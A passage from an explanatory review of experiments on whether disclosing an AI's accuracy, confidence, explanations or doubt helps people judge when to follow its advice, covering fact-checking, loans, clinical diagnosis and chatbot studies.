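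The extra detail raised correct acceptances from 88% to 94%. An acceptance counted as correct only if the participant chose the recommended drone when it was the better one and also recognised whether the aid's information was accurate. Participants also made correct decisions faster, in an average of 13.5 seconds instead of 18. But the detail had no significant effect on how often they rejected wrong advice.

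The detailed display modestly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, since they accepted more right advice without clearly accepting more wrong advice. It did not help them catch more of the aid's harmful mistakes, even though the evidence was on the screen. Among people with the detailed display, those whose aid was reliable 90% of the time rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, while those whose aid was reliable 65% of the time rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people checked less carefully when they knew that the aid was usually right. Participants had read that it was "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable", without a percentage. A favourable description of an aid's overall reliability might therefore weaken the effect of more specific information, although these participants also learned from feedback how often the aid was right.

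### Agreement that meant nothing

Mishra and colleagues provide the clearest example of case-level information that made advice more persuasive without making mistakes easier to spot. In their 2026 experiment, 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, which assessed each car separately from the photographs, from data such as age and mileage, and from everything together. Three car experts decided the right answers.

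All participants saw the overall assessment, and half also saw the photo and data assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the photo and data assessments agreed on half of them and disagreed on the other half. The overall assessment was right on 75% of the cars in each half, so agreement between the other two did not indicate whether it was right.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
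|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Assessments agree, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Assessments disagree, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Assessments disagree, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% |

When people could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed right advice about 9 percentage points more often and wrong advice 12 points more often. Seeing that the assessments disagreed made almost no difference. Final accuracy still rose by 3.8 points on the cars where the assessments agreed, because the advice was right three times out of four. Measuring only accuracy might therefore have made the display look successful.

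Both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants may still have found the agreement convincing because two independent experts who agree are more likely to be right than one. Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants may have gone along with the apparent majority, though they did not test this against other explanations.

Half of the participants also read the model's reasons for its advice. These explanations increased the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they followed rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The two increases did not differ significantly from each other either, so Mishra and colleagues do not treat the result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

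The experiment shows how people respond to uninformative agreement, but not whether they could use disagreement as a warning if it did predict mistakes, as it may in other systems. Participants got no feedback and no explanation of what disagreement meant, so they had little chance to learn.

### What case-level information has to do

Information about individual cases can improve people's choices only if it separates cases in which the AI is more likely than the user to be right from cases in which it is less likely. In a task with two options, it must identify some disagreements between the user and the AI in which the AI's chance of being right is above 50% and others in which it is below 50%. Agreement between the two car assessments did not separate these cases at all, because the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

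Even calibrated confidence scores can fail the test. Take the AI with varied scores from the earlier example, and compare it with one whose scores are closer together. Both are calibrated and right on 80% of cases overall. The user is again right on 70% of each group of cases, and for simplicity we assume two possible answers and unrelated mistakes:

| | AI right | AI right when they disagree | Better choice in a disagreement |
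|---|---|---|---|
| Varied scores: 90% confident | 90% | 79% | Follow the AI |
| Varied scores: 65% confident | 65% | 44% | Keep own answer |
| Close scores: 85% confident | 85% | 71% | Follow the AI |
| Close scores: 72.5% confident | 72.5% | 53% | Follow the AI |

The close scores are truthful and distinguish better answers from worse ones, but they don't help this user decide, because the user should follow the AI either way. The same scores would help a user who is right on 80% of both groups of cases, because 80% lies between 72.5% and 85%. Whether a disclosure is useful therefore depends on the user as well as the AI.

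The test is less strict for people who know how sure they are of each answer. If their certainty is realistic and unrelated to the AI's mistakes, someone who is 75% sure should keep their answer when the AI's confidence score is 72.5% but switch when it is 85%. Two scores lead to different decisions only when the person's certainty falls between them, so scores that are further apart affect more decisions.

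A developer can check whether scores meet the condition before showing them. People like the intended users would answer a set of test cases without the AI, and the developer would then sort the cases by the AI's confidence and compare its accuracy with theirs at each level. If the AI is more accurate at every level, the scores give the average user no reason to reject its advice, and showing them would probably work no better than telling users to follow it. The same check would work for warnings about types of case or for agreement between assessments.

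People can still underuse information that passes this check. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people who checked facts with the help of AI predictions and found that they gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment rather than because they distrusted the AI. Overconfidence may also have kept the loan participants from using an overall accuracy figure.

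## Does disclosure help people and AI together beat either alone?

People can do much better with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone. Researchers therefore distinguish augmentation, in which people do better with the AI than without it, from complementarity (sometimes called synergy), in which people and AI together do better than either alone.

In the earlier example of 100 cases, Ana improved from 70 right answers to 75 with the AI's help. That is augmentation but not complementarity, because the AI alone got 80 right. Ben reached complementarity with 83. No user could get more than 94 right by choosing between the two answers, because both were wrong on the other six cases.

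Which comparison matters depends on whether the AI could make the decision alone. If the law requires a loan officer to decide, a bank wants to know whether the officer does better with the AI than without it. If the bank could let the AI decide, accuracy would justify keeping the officer only if the two together did better than either alone.

### Two conditions

The user and the AI together can beat either alone only if they make mistakes on different cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the cases that only the human gets right the "opportunity" and the cases that only the AI gets right the "risk". In the example, the opportunity is 14 cases and the risk is 24. If the AI had also been right on those 14, Ben could not have improved on the AI's accuracy.

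Someone must also know whom to follow. Campagner and colleagues derive exact conditions for yes-or-no questions, assuming that users never change an answer that the AI agrees with:

gain over the AI = right answers kept against wrong advice − wrong answers kept against right advice

gain over the user alone = wrong answers changed to right advice − right answers given up for wrong advice

Complementarity requires both gains to be positive. Ben meets this requirement, with gains of 3 (11 − 8) and 13 (16 − 3), but Ana does not, with gains of −5 (7 − 12) and 5 (12 − 7). Users beat the AI only if they are right more than half the time when they disagree with it and keep their own answer. They cannot check this as they go, because complementarity can only be established after the fact, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out.

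The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues collected illustrate the rule. The last column, calculated from their counts, covers disagreements in which clinicians kept their own diagnosis:

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Kept diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
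| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Clinicians did better with the AI than without it in all seven studies, but they outperformed the AI alone in only the last three. Campagner and colleagues attribute the other four results to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts do not fit that explanation well, because clinicians in those four studies kept about 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. They fell short of the AI because they also kept 59% to 84% of their wrong answers when it was right. Following more of the AI's advice would probably have brought them closer to its accuracy, and an accuracy figure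 might have led them to do so.

Complementarity is also a poor measure of how well people judge when to follow the AI's advice. RAIR and RSR add up to about 127% in the heart study and 111% in the ulcerative colitis study, so the heart clinicians were better at telling right advice from wrong. Yet only the ulcerative colitis group beat the AI, because those clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

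### What 106 experiments found

The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

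The researchers combined results from different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| People with AI compared with | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
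| The better of the two, when the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI help improved people's results, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing among fixed options, as in the experiments on accuracy disclosure, and these showed a loss (−0.27). Tasks in which people created something, such as text, showed a gain (0.19) that could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

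Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average across the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues compared, and they suggest that researchers give these features less attention. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment within one experiment. An average would also hide opposite effects like those Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found, where showing confidence improved people's accuracy with a good classifier and reduced it with a poor one.

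In October 2026 the same team published an update limited to generative AI, such as chatbots (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new studies. The first results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People again did better with AI than alone (+0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35).

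The second result comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others did not test the AI alone. The team checked samples of 30 papers by hand at each stage, which is few given how much of the work was automated. The review included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the systems are probably older than those now in use. Unlike the 2024 review, this one found that AI help improved people's performance over working alone more when the AI gave explanations. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI came closer to complementarity. The team treats both findings as leads for further experiments, because the studies also differed in other ways.

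### Would feedback change the picture?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 review underestimates what people and AI can do together because most participants had little chance to learn. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that studies typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 trials. Only ten papers included groups that were told the right answer after each case.

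| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies with AI explanations | +0.30 | −0.31 |

These are again values of *g* against the better of people and AI alone. The pattern is plausible, because people who see both an explanation and the outcome can learn which explanations accompany mistakes. But the evidence is weak. Neither positive figure is clearly different from zero, and the +0.30 comes from 24 comparisons. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 74 papers randomly varied whether people got feedback. A loan officer who waits years to find out whether an applicant repays would also learn little this way.

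Neither review by Vaccaro and colleagues reports whether disclosing the AI's overall accuracy made a difference. In the fake-review and loan experiments, people who saw this figure were still much less accurate than the AI. The closest test is the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues. People who saw the AI's overall accuracy did about as well as the AI alone, while those who saw a confidence score for each prediction did slightly better than either the AI or people alone.

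### Why a better AI is harder to beat

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI systems for different tasks were all 73% accurate. On fake reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

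Part of the pattern would appear even if people chose equally well in every task. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time alone, accepts half of the advice that would correct a mistake (a RAIR of 50%) and keeps three quarters of their right answers against wrong advice (an RSR of 75%). If the user's and the AI's errors are unrelated, the results are:

| AI alone | Together | Compared with the better of the two |
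|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | +2 points |
| 80% | 78.5% | −1.5 points |
| 90% | 82% | −8 points |

As the AI improves, the user answers more questions correctly but falls further behind the AI. A decline in complementarity is therefore not evidence that people are using AI worse than before.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In the model, people treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. A doctor might see a worrying test result, then take the AI's warning as a second reason for concern although the AI based it on the same test. When the overlap is small, people and AI do best together until the AI is good enough to do better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse. With high overlap, the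 human does best alone until the AI does better alone, and combining them is never the best choice. Amin and colleagues conclude that full automation eventually does best in every case, unless people also get better at using the AI.

Developers might try to build systems that make different mistakes from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested current models on forecasting questions and found that the models' errors did not naturally have the pattern needed for people and AI together to beat either alone. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had limited effect.

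### Fact-checkers who overrated what they knew

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines how best to divide work between people and an AI. Participants rated how likely it was that statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiments took place in 2024, also produced a probability for each statement. The researchers calibrated these probabilities, explained the calibration to participants and checked that they understood it.

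In the first stage, 1,501 people each rated 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. They classified 73.5% correctly, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but not on the same statements. People did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, for instance, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have done better by following the AI.

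This suggested leaving the clear cases to the AI and the uncertain ones to people. In the second stage, new participants worked under several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
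| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with the AI's probability | 74.9% |

Both ways of dividing the cases between people and the AI beat either working alone, but showing people the AI's probability for every case did not. Showing people the probability on their share of the divided cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The best statistical combination of people's ratings and the AI's reached about 75.3%, so there was little left to gain.

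To find out why people underused the AI, Agarwal and colleagues had to separate two biases. People might give the AI's information too little weight, or give their own too much. Either would make them follow the AI too seldom. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They used ratings made without the AI to measure how good people's own information was. If 80% of the statements that people rated 95% were true, that information was worth 80%.
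2. They estimated what this information would have been when people also saw the AI's probability, allowing for the fact that people then searched less and worked faster.
3. They matched the two sets of ratings by rank. For a given AI probability, they assumed that people with stronger evidence of their own for a statement also gave it a higher final rating.
4. They compared the resulting rule with an ideal one, which gives each source the weight that best predicts the truth.
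5. They corrected one bias at a time and calculated the effect on accuracy.

Correcting the weight that people gave their own information raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI's information raised it by only 0.1. Removing all errors in combining the two sources would have raised it by 2.2 points.

In a simplified version of the model, participants raised the odds from their own evidence to the power of 1.6 and the odds from the AI's evidence to the power of 0.8, where 1 would be the ideal weight for both. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, a participant's own evidence makes a statement 70% likely to be true, and the AI's independent evidence makes it 25% likely. Multiplying the odds gives (70/30) × (25/75) = 0.78, or a 44% chance that the statement is true. Participants using the model's weights would instead put the chance at 62% and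 wrongly favour "true". Correcting only the AI's weight lowers this to 56%, while correcting only their own lowers it to 49%, just enough to change the answer to "false".

Participants rated some statements as certainly false, but 29% of those were true, which is a more direct sign of overconfidence. An accuracy figure for the AI does not correct this overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues consider whether a developer could compensate by exaggerating the AI's confidence, but they warn that the benefit may fade as people learn that the numbers are wrong.

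The conclusion may not apply to experts. In an earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, the corresponding weights were 0.87 for their own information and 0.26 for the AI's, so the radiologists mainly undervalued the AI. The fact-checking analysis also assumes that all participants combined information by the same rule, and the researchers did not preregister this part of their plan.

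Agarwal and colleagues' method for designing the arrangements assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin and colleagues object that this assumption usually fails when people and AI share information. Agarwal and colleagues found small departures from it, but their first-stage results predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements they tested to within 1.6 points.

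In an August 2026 revision, they applied the same method to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. They ran no new experiment with people, so apart from the AI's own accuracy these are predictions based on how people behaved in 2024:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
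| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people still take about one case in seven but add only about 0.4 points. The AI may be even better than the table shows. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### What no rule can guarantee

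Combining two opinions is risky even when neither side is overconfident. The "no free lunch" theorem by Peng and colleagues applies when all mistakes count equally and a fixed rule combines two calibrated probabilities without any other information about the case. Under these conditions, rules such as averaging the probabilities or following whoever is more confident will sometimes do worse than either side alone.

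For example, suppose a user and an AI answer 100 questions:

| Questions | Right answer | AI | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | Yes, 80% sure | Yes, 80% sure |
| 10 | Yes | No, 60% sure | No, 60% sure |
| 15 | No | Yes, 80% sure | No, 60% sure |
| 15 | No | No, 60% sure | Yes, 80% sure |

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 questions, and both are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 75 answers with 80% confidence and gets 60 right, and gives 25 with 60% confidence and gets 15 right, for a total of 75 right answers. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong. Following the more confident one or averaging their probabilities therefore gives only 60 right answers.

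The proof generalises this construction. Unless a rule always sides with the same party, it overrules each party at some combination of probabilities. Peng and colleagues build cases in which the overruled party is right, then join them into one set on which the rule does worse than every party.

The theorem does not rule out complementarity. Someone who knew the joint record in this example would answer "no" in every disagreement and get 90 questions right. Peng and colleagues point to independent errors, overrides made with complete certainty, and methods that learn from such records which side to trust on which cases as possible ways to achieve complementarity. Campagner and colleagues add that the person deciding could also look at the case itself, not just at the two opinions.

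If only overall accuracy were disclosed, the user would learn only that the AI is right 75% of the time, as often as the user is. It would be more useful to disclose how often the AI was right when people like the user disagreed with it, ideally for each type of disagreement.

### Should people simply rely on AI more?

If an AI is more accurate than its users and they cannot tell when it is wrong, they make better decisions by following it more often. Disclosing its accuracy would therefore help them even if it only increased their reliance on the AI.

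Schoeffer and colleagues give a further reason. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A user who rejects 21 of its recommendations can correct at most 10 mistakes and must reject at least 11 right answers. So anyone who follows less than 80% of this AI's advice will do worse than the AI, however well they choose which advice to reject. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the minimum is 90%.

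But users who follow all of an AI's advice add nothing to its accuracy, and they remove a check on its mistakes. People may also look less carefully once they expect the AI to be right. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. This had only a small effect on the quality of their own information, but the harm could be greater where careful human review is the only protection against a serious error.

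Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 loans. Forty-five of these mistakes cost the bank $1,000 each, and five cost $100,000 each:

| | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Officer always follows the AI | 95.0% | $545,000 |
| Officer prevents four of the five large losses but also rejects 60 right recommendations, at $1,000 each | 89.4% | $205,000 |

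The second officer relies on the AI less and is less accurate, but saves the bank $340,000. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this argument for settings such as radiology and bail, where keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they reduce rare but very harmful errors.

That condition matters because an officer who rejected the same 60 right recommendations but caught none of the large losses would only add $60,000 to the cost. Most of the experiments on accuracy disclosure counted all mistakes equally, so they provide little evidence that people catch the most serious ones. An organisation that keeps people in charge for this reason would have to test whether they catch those mistakes.

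Dividing the work between people and AI still leaves some AI errors unreviewed. In the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement let the AI decide alone even when it was only about 70% sure, so around three in ten of those borderline decisions would be wrong. That may be acceptable for statements from Wikipedia, where people would have done no better. For loans or diagnoses, the confidence required for the AI to decide alone should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

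## Do the findings hold for chatbots and for professionals?

Most experiments on accuracy disclosure used a classifier built for one task and volunteers recruited online. Many people now take advice from general-purpose chatbots, which have no single accuracy figure to disclose. Some of the most important AI advice goes to professionals such as doctors, who know far more about the task than the volunteers.

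### Why a chatbot has no single accuracy

A chatbot's accuracy depends on what each user asks, whereas a loan classifier always answers the same question about the same kind of case. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of grammar questions and 60% of tax questions. It will be right 91.5% of the time for someone who asks 90% grammar questions and 10% tax questions, but only 63.5% of the time for someone who asks 10% grammar questions and 90% tax questions.

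The strongest current models are uneven in this way. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on factual knowledge. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

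Accuracy also leaves out what a chatbot does when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced a test of factual knowledge, therefore reports two numbers. One is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. The other is the "hallucination rate", which is how often the model guesses wrongly instead of declining to answer when it doesn't know. Together they determine how far a user can trust an answer that the chatbot does give:

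share of given answers that are right = accuracy ÷ [accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate]

Suppose two chatbots each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses wrongly on 24 of the other 40, and the other on only 2:

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent guesser | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| Rare guesser | 60% | 5% | 97% |

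A "60% accurate" label would fit both, although a user has much more reason to doubt an answer from the first. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the most accurate models did not lead its combined ranking, because they guessed too often. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26%.

The score also depends on the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions from this test that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected others, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Developers can also choose how much computing effort a model spends on each answer. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported the model's highest score across all effort settings, so the model may score lower at the setting a user has.

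A chatbot's accuracy score may not predict how well people do with its help, even when the score covers the right subject. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study in which members of the public used leading language models to work out what illness a person might have and what care to seek. The participants did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources.

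### Carrying expectations from one task to another

Users who have seen a chatbot do one task may try to infer how well it will do another. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes research in which people predicted this well for other people but poorly for language models. In related work by Dreyfuss and Raux, people expected the same things to be hard for a model as for a human. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Erlei and colleagues in which an AI's mistake on one prediction task made people hand it fewer decisions on a second, independent task.

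Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked these expectations step by step in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They asked 240 Americans to work with one simulated assistant on three tasks, in varying order. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Participants saw none of these figures. The assistant's overall accuracy would have been 60%, twice its accuracy on grammar and far below its accuracy on pictures.

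Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This standard is strict because good work on one task is some evidence that a system is good in general. In this experiment, however, that inference would have misled people who went from pictures to grammar.

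Within each task, participants learned in the right direction but slowly. The researchers compared them with an ideal learner who follows this rule:

change in estimate = (result − current estimate) ÷ (n + t)

The result is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *t* is the number of rounds seen so far. *n* measures how firmly the learner held the first estimate, as if it rested on *n* earlier rounds. Suppose the first estimate is 70%, *n* is 9, and the AI gets the first question wrong. The ideal learner's estimate falls by 70 ÷ 10 = 7 points, to 63%. Participants moved about half as far as the ideal learner, which here would leave them at about 66.5%.

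The researchers worked out *n* by asking participants how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate. Many gave inconsistent replies, so the strictest analysis covers only 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds. Looser rules for including rounds gave almost the same result. But errors in measuring *n* would make people look like slower learners than they were, so "half" is a rough figure.

Participants let the AI answer more often on travel and pictures than on grammar, so reliance followed actual performance to some extent. But each accuracy level was tested on only one task, so the difference could also reflect how hard people found the tasks. Participants' own estimates predicted their choices more directly. The odds of letting the AI answer were about 21% higher for each 10-point increase in their estimate of its accuracy, and about 14% lower for each 10-point increase in their confidence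 in themselves.

Someone who is slow to update their estimate of a chatbot's accuracy will trust it too much or too little for some time after changing tasks. A separate accuracy figure for each task could shorten that period. Biswas and colleagues recommend such figures but did not test them.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

A chatbot developer who cannot give users a single accuracy percentage can still change how the advice is presented. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of doing this. The researchers recruited 400 people and analysed the answers of 397. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After giving their own answers, they saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and answered again. The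 researchers varied whether the advice was good or bad.

One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the recommended answer.

The table covers cases in which people's first answers differed from the advice. For the jars, "followed" means that they moved their estimate towards the advice at all:

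| | Law: right advice followed | Law: wrong advice followed | Jars: helpful advice followed | Jars: unhelpful advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the law questions, people seem to have followed wrong advice less often with each of the three changes, although the result for the disclaimer was borderline (p = 0.05). They also seem to have followed right advice less often with highlighting and implied answers, but chance could explain those falls. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between right and wrong advice followed (p = 0.04).

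That is weak evidence for disclaimers. Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons without adjusting for their number, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance. Each group gave only about 200 answers to the law questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. General warnings had mixed results in other experiments too, and Blanchard and colleagues rate them among the weakest measures they reviewed.

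In the jar task, people relied less on advice when its answer was implied, whether or not the advice was helpful. Participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and some may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

The results for the jars also depend on how far people must move toward the advice to count as relying on it. If they must move almost all the way, highlighting reduced reliance on helpful advice from 47% to 30%, and the disclaimer reduced reliance on unhelpful advice from 32% to 21%. Both changes were significant. A user can therefore give advice some weight while becoming less willing to accept it completely, which a multiple-choice question cannot show.

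None of the three changes significantly improved final accuracy. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the law questions right before the advice and 46.1% after it. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever they or the AI had it. Their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they decided well, so they would have had trouble using it to decide when to switch.

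### Chatbot answers that express doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested a more selective kind of warning. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three groups also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

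One of these groups saw only plain answers. In another, half the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the last, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so people could not use the doubt to tell which answers were wrong.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
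|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group: plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| "I'm not sure" group: doubtful answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| "It's not clear" group: plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| "It's not clear" group: doubtful answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

In both groups, people followed fewer right answers when the AI expressed doubt, but the drop was larger for wrong answers. Final accuracy was 72.8% in the "I'm not sure" group and 63.9% in the group that saw only plain answers, a significant difference. The impersonal wording had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues describe the split between right and wrong answers as exploratory, so that finding is less certain than the overall gain in accuracy.

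Random expressions of doubt could help because people could check the advice, just as the students who judged tissue samples could. In the "I'm not sure" group, participants reported searching the web themselves for about 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't.

The gain also depended on how often the AI was wrong. In the "I'm not sure" group, doubt made people follow right answers 3 percentage points less often and wrong answers 8.4 points less often. At those rates, random doubts would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time. With a more accurate AI, they would lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. Chatbots would then need to express doubt mainly when they are likely to be wrong.

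People who worked without the AI answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, at least as well as any other group. On the questions that the AI got wrong, they answered 64.7% correctly, so expressions of doubt removed only part of the harm from the AI's wrong answers. Participants who saw "I'm not sure" were also less willing to use the system in future, which could be a drawback if the system is good.

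### What professionals do with AI advice

Professionals might be better than volunteers at spotting wrong advice, or they might be too attached to their own judgment. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) looked for both in four medical studies with about 15,000 decisions. The paper reports 330 clinicians in total, although the sizes of the four studies add up to 314. The studies cover the same kinds of diagnosis as the clinical results discussed earlier, and the clinicians again answered before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis.

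The researchers compared how often wrong advice misled clinicians with how often they rightly resisted it. They made a similar comparison for right advice. The last two columns give odds ratios, which here are roughly the ratios between the two counts:

| Study | Clinicians | AI's accuracy | Misled by wrong advice, compared with resisting it | Rejected right advice, compared with accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
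| Endoscopy | 274 | 80% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee MRI | 12 | 80% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 0.19 | 0.20 |

In all four studies, clinicians whose first diagnosis was correct usually kept it when the AI was wrong. They differed much more in how often they accepted correct advice after a wrong first diagnosis. The radiologists who read knee scans rejected such advice about seven times for every time they accepted it, while the orthopaedists who read X-rays usually accepted it. The X-ray result comes from only seven people judging 12 images each, so it is weak evidence about orthopaedists in general.

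Less experienced clinicians were sometimes easier to sway. When shown the AI's diagnosis of a heart recording without an explanation, novices changed their own diagnosis in about a quarter of cases and experts in fewer than a tenth. In the endoscopy study, by far the largest, trainees and specialists did not differ significantly in how often they accepted correct advice or resisted wrong advice.

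Campagner and colleagues suggest making the radiologists more aware of what the AI can do. Disclosing its accuracy is one way to do that, but it might not help much, because the AI was only slightly more accurate than the radiologists working alone. The clinicians who read heart recordings had more to gain.

The researchers' account of the four studies does not mention telling clinicians how accurate the AI was, so the results show how professionals treat advice but not how they respond to an accuracy figure. None of the 18 studies in the main table of Blanchard and colleagues' review gave clinicians an AI's error rate either. Blanchard and colleagues were not looking for such trials, so some may exist.

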